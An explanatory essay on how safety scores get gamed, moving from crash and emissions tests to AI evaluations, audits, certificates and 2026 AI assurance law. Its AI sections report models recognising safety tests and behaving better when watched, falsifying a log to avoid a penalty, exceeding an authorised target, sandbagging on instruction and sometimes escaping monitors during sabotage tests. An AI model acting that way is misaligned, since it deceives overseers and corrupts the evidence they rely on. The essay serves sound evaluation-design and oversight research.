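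The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, crashes new cars and rates how well they protect the people inside. Carmakers advertise good ratings and try to avoid bad ones. The institute usually buys the cars from dealers, so carmakers cannot send it specially prepared ones. It also adds harder tests when most cars do well on the old ones. In 2012 it began running crashes in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Just three of the first 11 models tested earned one of the top two ratings.

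Carmakers responded by strengthening their cars, but some strengthened only the side the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned the top rating for protecting drivers. Only one protected passengers as well. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year, and carmakers reinforced that side too.

Back-seat protection was another gap. When the institute updated a test in 2022 to include a dummy in the back seat, only two of the first 15 small SUVs tested earned the top rating, and nine earned the lowest.

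Even so, in the institute's analysis of real crashes, drivers of cars with the top rating in an older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. The institute has an interest in showing that its tests work, and people who choose safe cars may also drive more carefully. But careful driving is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, and this link to deaths is far more direct than the evidence behind most safety scores.

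Carmakers can fake crash tests. In 2023 the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, owned by Toyota, admitted that it had rigged official safety tests. Its staff had altered door panels for side-impact tests and set off airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensors. Daihatsu had prepared the cars and run many of the tests itself. The institute avoids this by buying cars from dealers.

The institute's crash ratings also mainly cover the people inside the car. A tall, heavy pickup can protect its driver well but be more likely to kill a pedestrian, and a buyer who looks only at those ratings will not learn of that risk.

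### What separated the measures that held

| Measure | Could the tested party predict the test? | Who ran it? | Independent second measure | Cheapest way to a better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel emissions in the US | Yes, exactly | Carmakers and regulators, in laboratories | None in routine use before 2015 | Software that recognised the test |
| European fuel economy | Yes, exactly | Facilities that carmakers funded | Fuel-card records, which regulators did not use | A specially prepared car |
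| Chicago school tests | Partly; old versions came back | School staff | Occasional retests | Changing answers |
| English waiting times | Yes, with a fixed threshold | The trusts reported on themselves | Patient surveys and rare spot checks | Reclassifying cases or delaying other patients |
| Independent crash ratings | Yes, but new tests keep coming | An institute funded by insurers | Deaths in real crashes | Mostly a stronger car |

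The features work together, because each affects whether faking pays. Let *c* be the cost of a real improvement and *k* the cost of faking one, with *p* and *F* again the chance of getting caught and the penalty. An organisation that cares only about money will fake if

*k* + *p* · *F* < *c*

A predictable test lowers *k* because the organisation knows what to prepare for. Letting the organisation run the test lowers both *k* and *p*. An independent second measure raises *p*.

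Volkswagen's penalties show how much *p*, the chance of getting caught, matters. The company paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each affected car. If cheating saved a hypothetical $500 per car, a 7% chance of getting caught would have made it cost more than it saved, on average. The penalties were large enough to deter cheating, but the company evidently did not expect to get caught or to pay so much.

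The institute publishes its crash procedures in advance because carmakers need years to redesign a car. This predictability did less damage than one might expect, since most carmakers still made real improvements. Knowing the test let them neglect the passenger side, but they could not fake protection on the driver's side, because a car has to absorb the force of the crash whether or not its designers knew the angle. Surprise matters much more when faking is easy, as it was for software that only had to detect a laboratory test.

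Of the four features, the independent second measure has the strongest supporting evidence. In every case, people discovered the problem by comparing the official score with something the tested organisation did not control, such as road emissions, fuel purchases, a guarded retest, patients' memories or a crash on the other side of the car. This evidence is biased, however, because researchers can document gaming only where such a second measure exists. A score may seem free of gaming only because nobody has checked it against anything else.

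## How AI safety tests are gamed, and designs that make it harder

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it. A safety score can therefore mislead because of what the developer did, what the model did, or both. This can happen without dishonesty, since a developer may accidentally train a model on test questions, and a model may behave more carefully in a test because it resembles situations where training rewarded care.

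### Training on the test

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to report new models' progress. Each problem comes from a public software project whose programmers had already fixed it. OpenAI published the set in 2024 but stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

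OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model, given only a problem's reference number, reproduced details of the fix, including the line numbers.

Engineers also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, which were ones an earlier model often failed. Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem never mentioned, and the model's reasoning referred to the later version of the software that had introduced that setting.

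This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI did not say how many answers each model had seen, so nobody can calculate how much contamination raised the scores. The evidence also doesn't show that developers intended to train on the answers, because the answers were in public code and developers train on huge amounts of it.

SWE-bench Verified measures capability, but in safety testing the effect of contamination depends on what a high score means. A model trained on the answers to a test of dangerous biological knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. A developer that wanted a reassuring result on such a test would gain more from weak elicitation. But a model trained on the requests in a refusal test looks safer than it is.

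There is no well-documented case of a developer deliberately training on a safety test. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that no major developer adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, so outsiders could hardly detect such training.

### Choosing what to submit and report

Shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies do this and publish only the score they preferred. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

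The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the gap between the identical copies was due to chance, and a company that published only the better score would have moved up four places without having a better model. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they do not know how much Meta gained. Most of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but picking the better of two noisy scores gives an advantage no matter who measures it.

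The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one customers get. Meta earned a high ranking with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download.

Developers can also choose the test settings. OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 problems, while Anthropic used all 500. Anthropic also averaged its scores over 5 runs for some models and 25 for another. These differences can have innocent causes, such as a rushed launch, but being free to choose the settings lets developers pick the ones that make their results look best.

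Safety scores can mislead in a similar way to these capability and popularity scores, even when the developer is open about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often Astra and two earlier models refuse harmful requests from automated attackers. The attackers wrote these requests to defeat earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do worse. Suppose an old model and a new one each fall for 10% of attacks, independently of each other. If a test includes only attacks that defeated the old model, the old model will refuse none and the new one will refuse 90%, even though they are equally safe.

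OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are to be expected. Half the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes them better evidence. Astra also did better than earlier models against a separate group of attackers that adapted to its answers and differed greatly from those used in training. So some of the improvement is probably real, but the comparison on the fixed set of requests can't show how much.

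### How testers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example in which Claude 3.7 concluded that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that such mentions had risen from 2% to 20.6% in *alignment tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The increase occurred during a part of OpenAI o3's training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and included no alignment tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that the model never mentioned alignment tests when it took capability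 tests, so it was not calling everything an alignment test.

Later models mention tests often too. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about how its answers would be graded in 48%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than the company's earlier models. The percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

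A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In one OpenAI test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of its training run and its release, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had come to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model mentioned tests less than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could still often recognise them.

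Testers can also ask a model directly whether a record comes from a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

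Scores from direct questions probably overstate how often models recognise tests, because a model that can answer when asked may never consider the question unprompted. The scores could be too low if a model recognises a test but answers that it doesn't. The method also has large errors. All the models rated records written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, and questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The ranking of the 12 models is therefore less reliable than the finding that they all did much better than guessing.

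A third method is to look inside the model for patterns of activity associated with being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that by this measure Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Only people with access to the model's internals can make this measurement, and its accuracy depends on how well they understand the patterns.

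### Why recognition weakens a test

Suppose a model recognises a test in a fraction *a* of test runs. It misbehaves at a rate *r*₁ when it recognises the test and *r*₀ when it does not. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

*a* · *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₀

OpenAI's reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled, so the model may seldom suspect a test in real use. If so, the true rate is close to *r*₀.

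| Model | Recognises the test (*a*) | Misbehaves if it recognises the test (*r*₁) | Misbehaves otherwise (*r*₀) | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| New | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.25% |

The two models are equally dangerous in real use, but the new one looks four times as safe because it recognises tests more often. Running more trials would make the figure more precise without correcting it. The developer ran the test honestly, and the model may have no plan to mislead. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model misbehaves in a simulation because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

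The effect of test awareness on behaviour seems to vary between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the awareness themselves. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions overall when it was aware of being tested, but that differences between the test scenarios explained this. Anthropic judged that awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. Testers therefore have to measure the effect for each model rather than assume that it is negligible or that it invalidates the test.

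Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made a safety test's results hard to interpret. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo Research found no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model's output referred to tests so often that Apollo did not think the results could provide much evidence either way without substantial further work.

The same question applies to one of OpenAI's best recent results. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stuck on a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A change this large may well be real, but a model that had learned to recognise this kind of test would also score zero. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to explain how its alignment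 tests related to training, and added that finding no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### Keeping the test out of the developer's hands

Keeping test questions secret prevents contamination, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every question an evaluator sends. The questions may therefore be secret only the first time they are used. Evaluators can instead run the model on machines that the developer cannot monitor, or replace the questions regularly.

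OpenAI tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but both models might have seen these older flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. It reports that Astra still did substantially better than Sol, so seeing the flaws in training is unlikely to explain Astra's whole lead.

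New questions are expensive because experts have to write and check them. Each new set may be harder or easier than the last, but evaluators can correct for this by giving the new set to older models too. New questions can also be faulty. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a model from recognising a test either, because an artificial question looks artificial even if nobody has seen it before.

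If the evaluator chooses the tests and settings, the developer cannot select the most flattering ones. The evaluator can even publish the full list of possible tests and draw a few at random. Suppose the list covers 50 kinds of threat, and the developer has prepared for 25 and would fail tests on the rest. If the evaluator draws five, the developer has about a 2.5% chance of passing them all. Evaluators need expertise and time to prepare so many tests, and a random draw doesn't help if the list omits an important threat.

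Unannounced tests stop a company from tightening its filters for the week of the test and loosening them afterwards. Some English hospitals did something similar when they brought in extra staff while officials were measuring waiting times. To run unannounced tests, evaluators need standing permission and accounts that look like any other customer's. This works only for released systems, because a developer always knows when it is handing over an unreleased one. Even if the company is unaware of a test, the model may recognise it from its content.

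### Checking which model, and how many runs

An evaluator can record a model's *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from its files. Changing any part of the files produces a different code, so a matching code later shows that the files have not changed. But outsiders cannot see which files a company's servers are using, so they need either someone inside the company or secure chips that certify what is running on them. The hash also has to cover the filters and standing instructions, because changing these can make the same model behave very differently.

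An easier check is to send the tested and released versions the same questions. If each version always gave the same answer to the same question, and the two versions differed on 1% of questions, 300 questions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. Real answers do vary, so evaluators have to repeat questions and compare how often each version gives each answer. This can reveal that a developer replaced the whole model, but not a change that affects only rare requests.

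The main drawback of matching is delay. Developers update their systems often, and if every update required a full set of new tests, they might postpone useful repairs. Requiring new tests only after changes to the model or its safeguards would reduce the delay, but someone independent would have to decide which changes count.

Disclosing all runs prevents selective reporting. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Readers who know that a score was the best of 27 can discount it. Disclosure costs little money, but if every bad result becomes public, companies may do less private testing, which is a good way to find faults before release. Disclosure also covers only the runs that an outsider can count, and a developer could try its 27 versions on an imitation of the test and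 submit only the best one.

### Evidence from beyond a single test

Independent second measures exposed the gaming of car, school and hospital scores. They could also expose the gaming of AI safety scores if the measures are unlike each other. If one AI model grades ten written tests, its mistakes can affect all ten scores, and evaluation awareness could bias them all in the same direction. Using several kinds of test costs more, and someone has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

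Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found that fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs contained attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service. OpenAI used over 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work to simulate how Astra would behave, and Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulations based on real tasks are less artificial than invented scenarios, though a model might still recognise that it is in one.

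These rates count only what the monitors caught. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected, and when told to carry out sabotage, it sometimes escaped the company's monitors. OpenAI has seen little sign of this without such instructions, but the result makes a low rate weaker evidence of safety. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, raises privacy concerns and finds harm only after the model is in use. Outsiders also cannot check the rate unless the developer gives them access to its data.

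Examining a model's internals can reveal that it recognises a test even when it does not say so. Researchers can also suppress the activity linked to recognising tests and see whether the model behaves worse, which would help them estimate *r*₀. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing this activity altered behaviour relevant to safety. But suppressing it may also disrupt something else, and will leave in place any pattern that researchers have not identified.

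### The case against secret tests

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems. Similar faults in a secret test could go unnoticed for years, and a developer that failed unfairly would have no way to show that the test was at fault. Other researchers could not repeat the test, so everyone would have to trust the evaluator as they once had to trust the developer.

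The conference standard that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would reduce this problem. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to rerun a test. If publishing the material would be dangerous, they could show it to confidential reviewers instead and still make a strong but qualified claim. One example in the proposal is that an outside team "found no CBRN uplift above threshold" (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). To evaluate this claim, reviewers would need the test procedure, the threshold, the reasons for choosing it and the range of cases covered. Developers almost never publish the procedure or the reasons.

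The objection justifies keeping as little secret as possible, but not publishing every question. An evaluator can publish the method, the threshold and the grader's error rates, and release the questions only after replacing them. Questions about biological weapons may have to stay secret permanently, so a second evaluator should review and rerun those tests. The worst arrangement is for the developer to know the questions when the public does not, because this allows gaming and prevents scrutiny.

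### What survives of the biological safeguard claim

"Our safeguards stop the model from giving dangerous biological help" would not survive these designs as worded. Several narrower claims could:

| Part of the claim | Most useful designs | What good results would support |
|---|---|---|
| The model could give meaningful help without safeguards | Several unlike measures; examination of internals for signs of underperformance | With safeguards off, the model gave at least this much help |
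| The safeguards withhold that help | Secret requests chosen by outside biologists; disclosure of all runs | The safeguards blocked this share of the requests, and this team found no way round them in this many hours |
| The safeguards cover every version | Matching tested and released models; unannounced tests | Every version that evaluators could reach had the same safeguards on the test dates |
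| Thieves cannot copy the model | None of these designs; this needs a security inspection | Nothing |
| The company will keep the safeguards in place | Repeated unannounced tests | The safeguards were still in place at the last test |

Monitoring adds less here than it does for everyday misbehaviour, because it can count the dangerous requests that the filters caught but not the ones they missed, which matter most.

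Evaluation awareness affects some of these claims more than others. A filter that screens the text of a request treats the same text alike whether a tester or an attacker sends it, so the model's evaluation awareness has little effect on whether the filter blocks a given list of requests. It matters more for refusals by the model itself, and most for a developer's claim that its model is too weak to help an attacker even without safeguards. A model that underperformed because it recognised the test would make that claim look true.

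## What a certificate attests, and who may issue one

An outsider has to examine a developer's organisation, or rely on a certifier that has done so, to check how well the developer protects its model from theft or whether its managers followed their own rules before a release. Secret questions and unannounced tests cannot show either. A certificate's value depends on what the standard requires and how much the examiner could see.

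### The chain behind a certificate

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate for the way it manages AI. The certificate is based on a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, written by two international bodies, ISO and IEC, which do not certify anyone themselves. Schellman, an American assessment firm, examined Anthropic and issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board had *accredited* Schellman, meaning it had checked that the firm was competent and impartial enough to certify others. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another, so that customers abroad can rely on their accreditations.

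Accreditation matters because anyone can sell a certificate. But an accreditor checks only a sample of a certifier's work and does not repeat the examination, so it can easily miss a mistake about one client. Accreditation also can't make up for a weak standard, because even a competent and honest certifier confirms only that a company meets the standard, however little that standard requires.

Certificates also differ in their subject:

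| Subject | What the examiner checks | What a certificate would show about the biological safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Whether one version passes fixed tests | This version blocked enough of the test requests |
| A management process | Whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them | The company assesses the risk, tests the safeguard and deals with failures |
| A person | Training, experience and exam results | The tester knew how to do the job |

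Only a product certificate is direct evidence about the safeguard, but it goes out of date when the developer changes the product. A process certificate covers how the company makes updates, so it can remain valid through many of them. A customer who sees a certifier's logo on a company's website may not realise which kind of certificate the company has.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management processes. A company decides which of its products and teams the certificate will cover. It then has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave out any of them if it gives a reason. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter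 check every year.

The standard sets no minimum score on any safety test. Suppose one developer decides that its safeguard must block 99.9% of dangerous biology requests, and another decides that 90% is enough. Both could get the certificate if they measure the rate, record it and act when it falls short of their target, though an auditor might ask how the second developer justified its target.

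Several large AI companies hold a certificate. Amazon's cloud business got one in 2024 for a few named services, and Google's cloud business and Microsoft followed. These certificates are not evidence that the companies' models are safe. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests in 2026, more than a year after Schellman certified the company. A company can have sensible procedures and still set up a test badly, so the breaches do not show that Schellman made a mistake.

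The certificate is still useful because a certifier who reads the records might discover that staff skipped a required review, which nobody could learn from examining the product.

### A standard that includes tests

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires policies and records, but it also requires technical tests in which people or programs try to make the agent leak data or give harmful answers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security. The service includes new tests every quarter.

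An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore better evidence of how a product behaves, and the evidence is seldom more than a few months old. The link with insurance may help, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want demanding tests. It has less reason to want them for catastrophes, because it pays no more than the policy limit.

AIUC-1 was designed for agents that businesses use, for example in customer service. A certificate for such an agent would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nothing about models that the developer keeps for internal use. Companies can also prepare more easily for regular tests against a published standard, which is how carmakers improved their official fuel figures.

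### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks sending messages to a model and the other spent two years inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to keep readers from treating such reports alike. Each level corresponds to a degree of confidence in the auditor's conclusion. The costs are the group's own very rough estimates.

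| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal data; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from many teams | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
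| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their internals; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That nobody has tampered with the monitoring, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware, buildings and records that nobody can secretly alter | That the chips were sound when they left the factory and the cryptography works |

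An auditor at level 1 could report that a team spent three weeks trying to bypass the biological safeguard and failed. At level 2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers get the model it had examined. These checks would expose a developer that reported only its best results, but they would not detect a whole system that the developer had hidden.

When the scale appeared, only some very recent outside assessments had reached Level 1, and none had gone further. Level 2 requires standard methods and agreed ways to protect trade secrets, which Brundage and colleagues expected to be possible by mid-2026. Whether the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI reach Level 2 depends on their terms of access.

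Several million dollars a year is a small sum for the leading developers, so money is not the main obstacle to the higher levels. Level 3 depends on tools that monitor every large training run and every release, and nobody has shown that such tools work across a whole company. One promising technique runs a test inside a sealed part of a chip, so that the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot read the questions. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues called level 3 at least very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but described both dates as uncertain.

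### What it would take to rule out deception

A system that the auditor has never heard of is the hardest to find. Auditors could search for one by accounting for the developer's computing power. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for 90 days supplies 216 million chip-hours. If the developer's declared work accounts for only 95% of them, the developer would have to explain the other 10.8 million, which is enough to keep 5,000 chips busy for the whole period.

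This method detects only large undisclosed uses of computing power. Fine-tuning that strips a model of its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that trained the model, so the auditor would not notice it. The auditor also has to know how many chips the developer actually has.

Level 4 therefore adds physical checks. Inspectors arrive at data centres without warning and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Other chips certify what software they are running. Several audit teams work separately, so one corrupt or careless team cannot hide a problem, and employees earn a reward for reporting undeclared computing. A determined cheat might still use a method nobody has anticipated.

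Few people who rely on a safety claim need this much certainty. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to try to cheat. For an ordinary customer, level 2 would already be a large improvement, because carelessness and selective reporting are probably more common than elaborate fraud.

### Examining the organisation

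Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should reach conclusions about the whole company, because good results for one part can mislead. A thorough test of the released model would not reveal an unfiltered version that staff use, a filter the company relaxes a week later or a poorly protected server. It could also miss a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a dangerous request, unless the testers thought to try one. An auditor of the whole company would ask which versions exist, who can change the filters and how the company guards the model.

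But auditing a whole company takes a much wider range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. He also warned that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An audit that covers everything thinly could be worse than a careful test of one safeguard, so auditors should state which parts they examined closely.

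### Conclusions that expire

A developer that changes its filters once a month will change them 36 times during a three-year certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or an accident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor filters and model behaviour continuously.

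The certificate would also list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a particular model and filter setting. If one of these conditions changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change. Aviation certifiers already work somewhat like this.

As with repeating tests after an update, the hard part is deciding which changes count. There is no agreed threshold for AI yet, and changing a few words in a model's standing instructions may affect its behaviour more than a large software update.

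### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could write the standards and do the checking themselves, but they have few people who understand the newest models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private companies to do much of the work. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has promoted a similar plan. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises how it would operate:

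1. The government decides which outcomes are acceptable, for instance how much risk of a serious accident.
2. It licenses *independent verification organisations*, which work out how to test for those outcomes.
3. A developer can volunteer for certification by one of them, and in return gets partial protection from lawsuits.
4. A verifier whose clients turn out not to meet the government's standards can lose its licence.

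Supporters see this as a sensible division of labour, in which elected governments make the political choice about risk and specialists compete to find better ways of measuring it. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could penalise the developers it oversees. According to Scholl, verifiers in Fathom's version lack this power, so their only real sanction is to drop a client and lose the income.

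Scholl's main objection is that developers would choose their own verifier. A verifier that demanded more than the legal minimum would lose clients to a faster, cheaper one. He compares the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to a more obliging agency. Assigning verifiers at random would solve this, but he thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

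He is right about the danger, but random assignment does not have to end all competition. A government could give more work to verifiers that find more planted faults. They would then compete on accuracy, which developers have little reason to reward.

Protecting certified companies from lawsuits also weakens the deterrent against false claims. In the earlier example of a company that places little value on its future, a penalty of about 153 kept it honest when the chance of detection was one half. If certification halved that penalty, the chance of detection would have to rise to about 81% to have the same effect. If certification removed the penalty, even certain detection would not be enough unless losing the certificate was itself a large penalty. Legal protection therefore makes sense only if the verifier is much better at finding false claims than courts, journalists and customers already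 are.

### The law in late 2026

No jurisdiction has adopted the full plan. The main rules in Europe and the United States differ widely in what they require:

| Rule | Who is checked | By whom | Against what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices | Often the provider itself; for some products, an approved certifier | The Act's requirements, or technical standards based on them | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
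| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models | The developer; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Act's duties, which a voluntary code spells out | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers of the most powerful models | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The law and the developer's own safety framework | Up to $3 million |
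| California SB 813 | Nobody, unless a developer volunteers | A verifier that the state has designated | Methods that the verifier proposes | None for developers; a verifier can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | A state agency, which can act on complaints | Rules on independence, competence and reporting | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
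| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work as intended | None |

The EU's *conformity assessment* is the closest of these to a product certificate. Before selling a high-risk system, and again after a substantial change, a provider has to show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

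General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, need no certificate. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code, they should generally bring in outside evaluators too, unless, for example, they cannot find a qualified one. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it, so it has more power to check a safety claim than any of the American rules provide.

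Illinois is the first American state to require regular outside audits of AI developers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it judges catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

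The developer writes the framework, so an audit could confirm that a company had kept undemanding promises. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports a different objection from TechNet, an industry group, which complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. That answer doesn't address whether two auditors would agree. They are more likely to agree on whether a company ran a promised test than on whether the test was good enough.

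The maximum penalty of $3 million is small for the companies concerned. At revenue of $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much about every 40 minutes. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, and the law creates no right for private citizens to sue. Publicity may therefore matter more than the fine, but summaries of the law differ on how much the audits will reveal. According to Hunton, both the public and the state will receive summarised, redacted reports, but according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the state will receive them in full. The alert also lists a rule that may prove just as useful, which from January 2027 bars developers from materially misrepresenting catastrophic risks or their compliance with their framework.

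California's SB 813 began as a plan by Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source. An early draft would have given certified developers some protection in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). As late as July 2026, a California State Assembly analysis described a new commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. The law the governor signed in September contains neither the protection nor the commission.

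The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how to designate verifiers. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, but not if it depends on the result. Developers benefit from hiring a verifier mainly because a court must treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This seems better for the public than immunity, since a careful developer can use the audit in its defence and a victim can still argue that the audit missed something.

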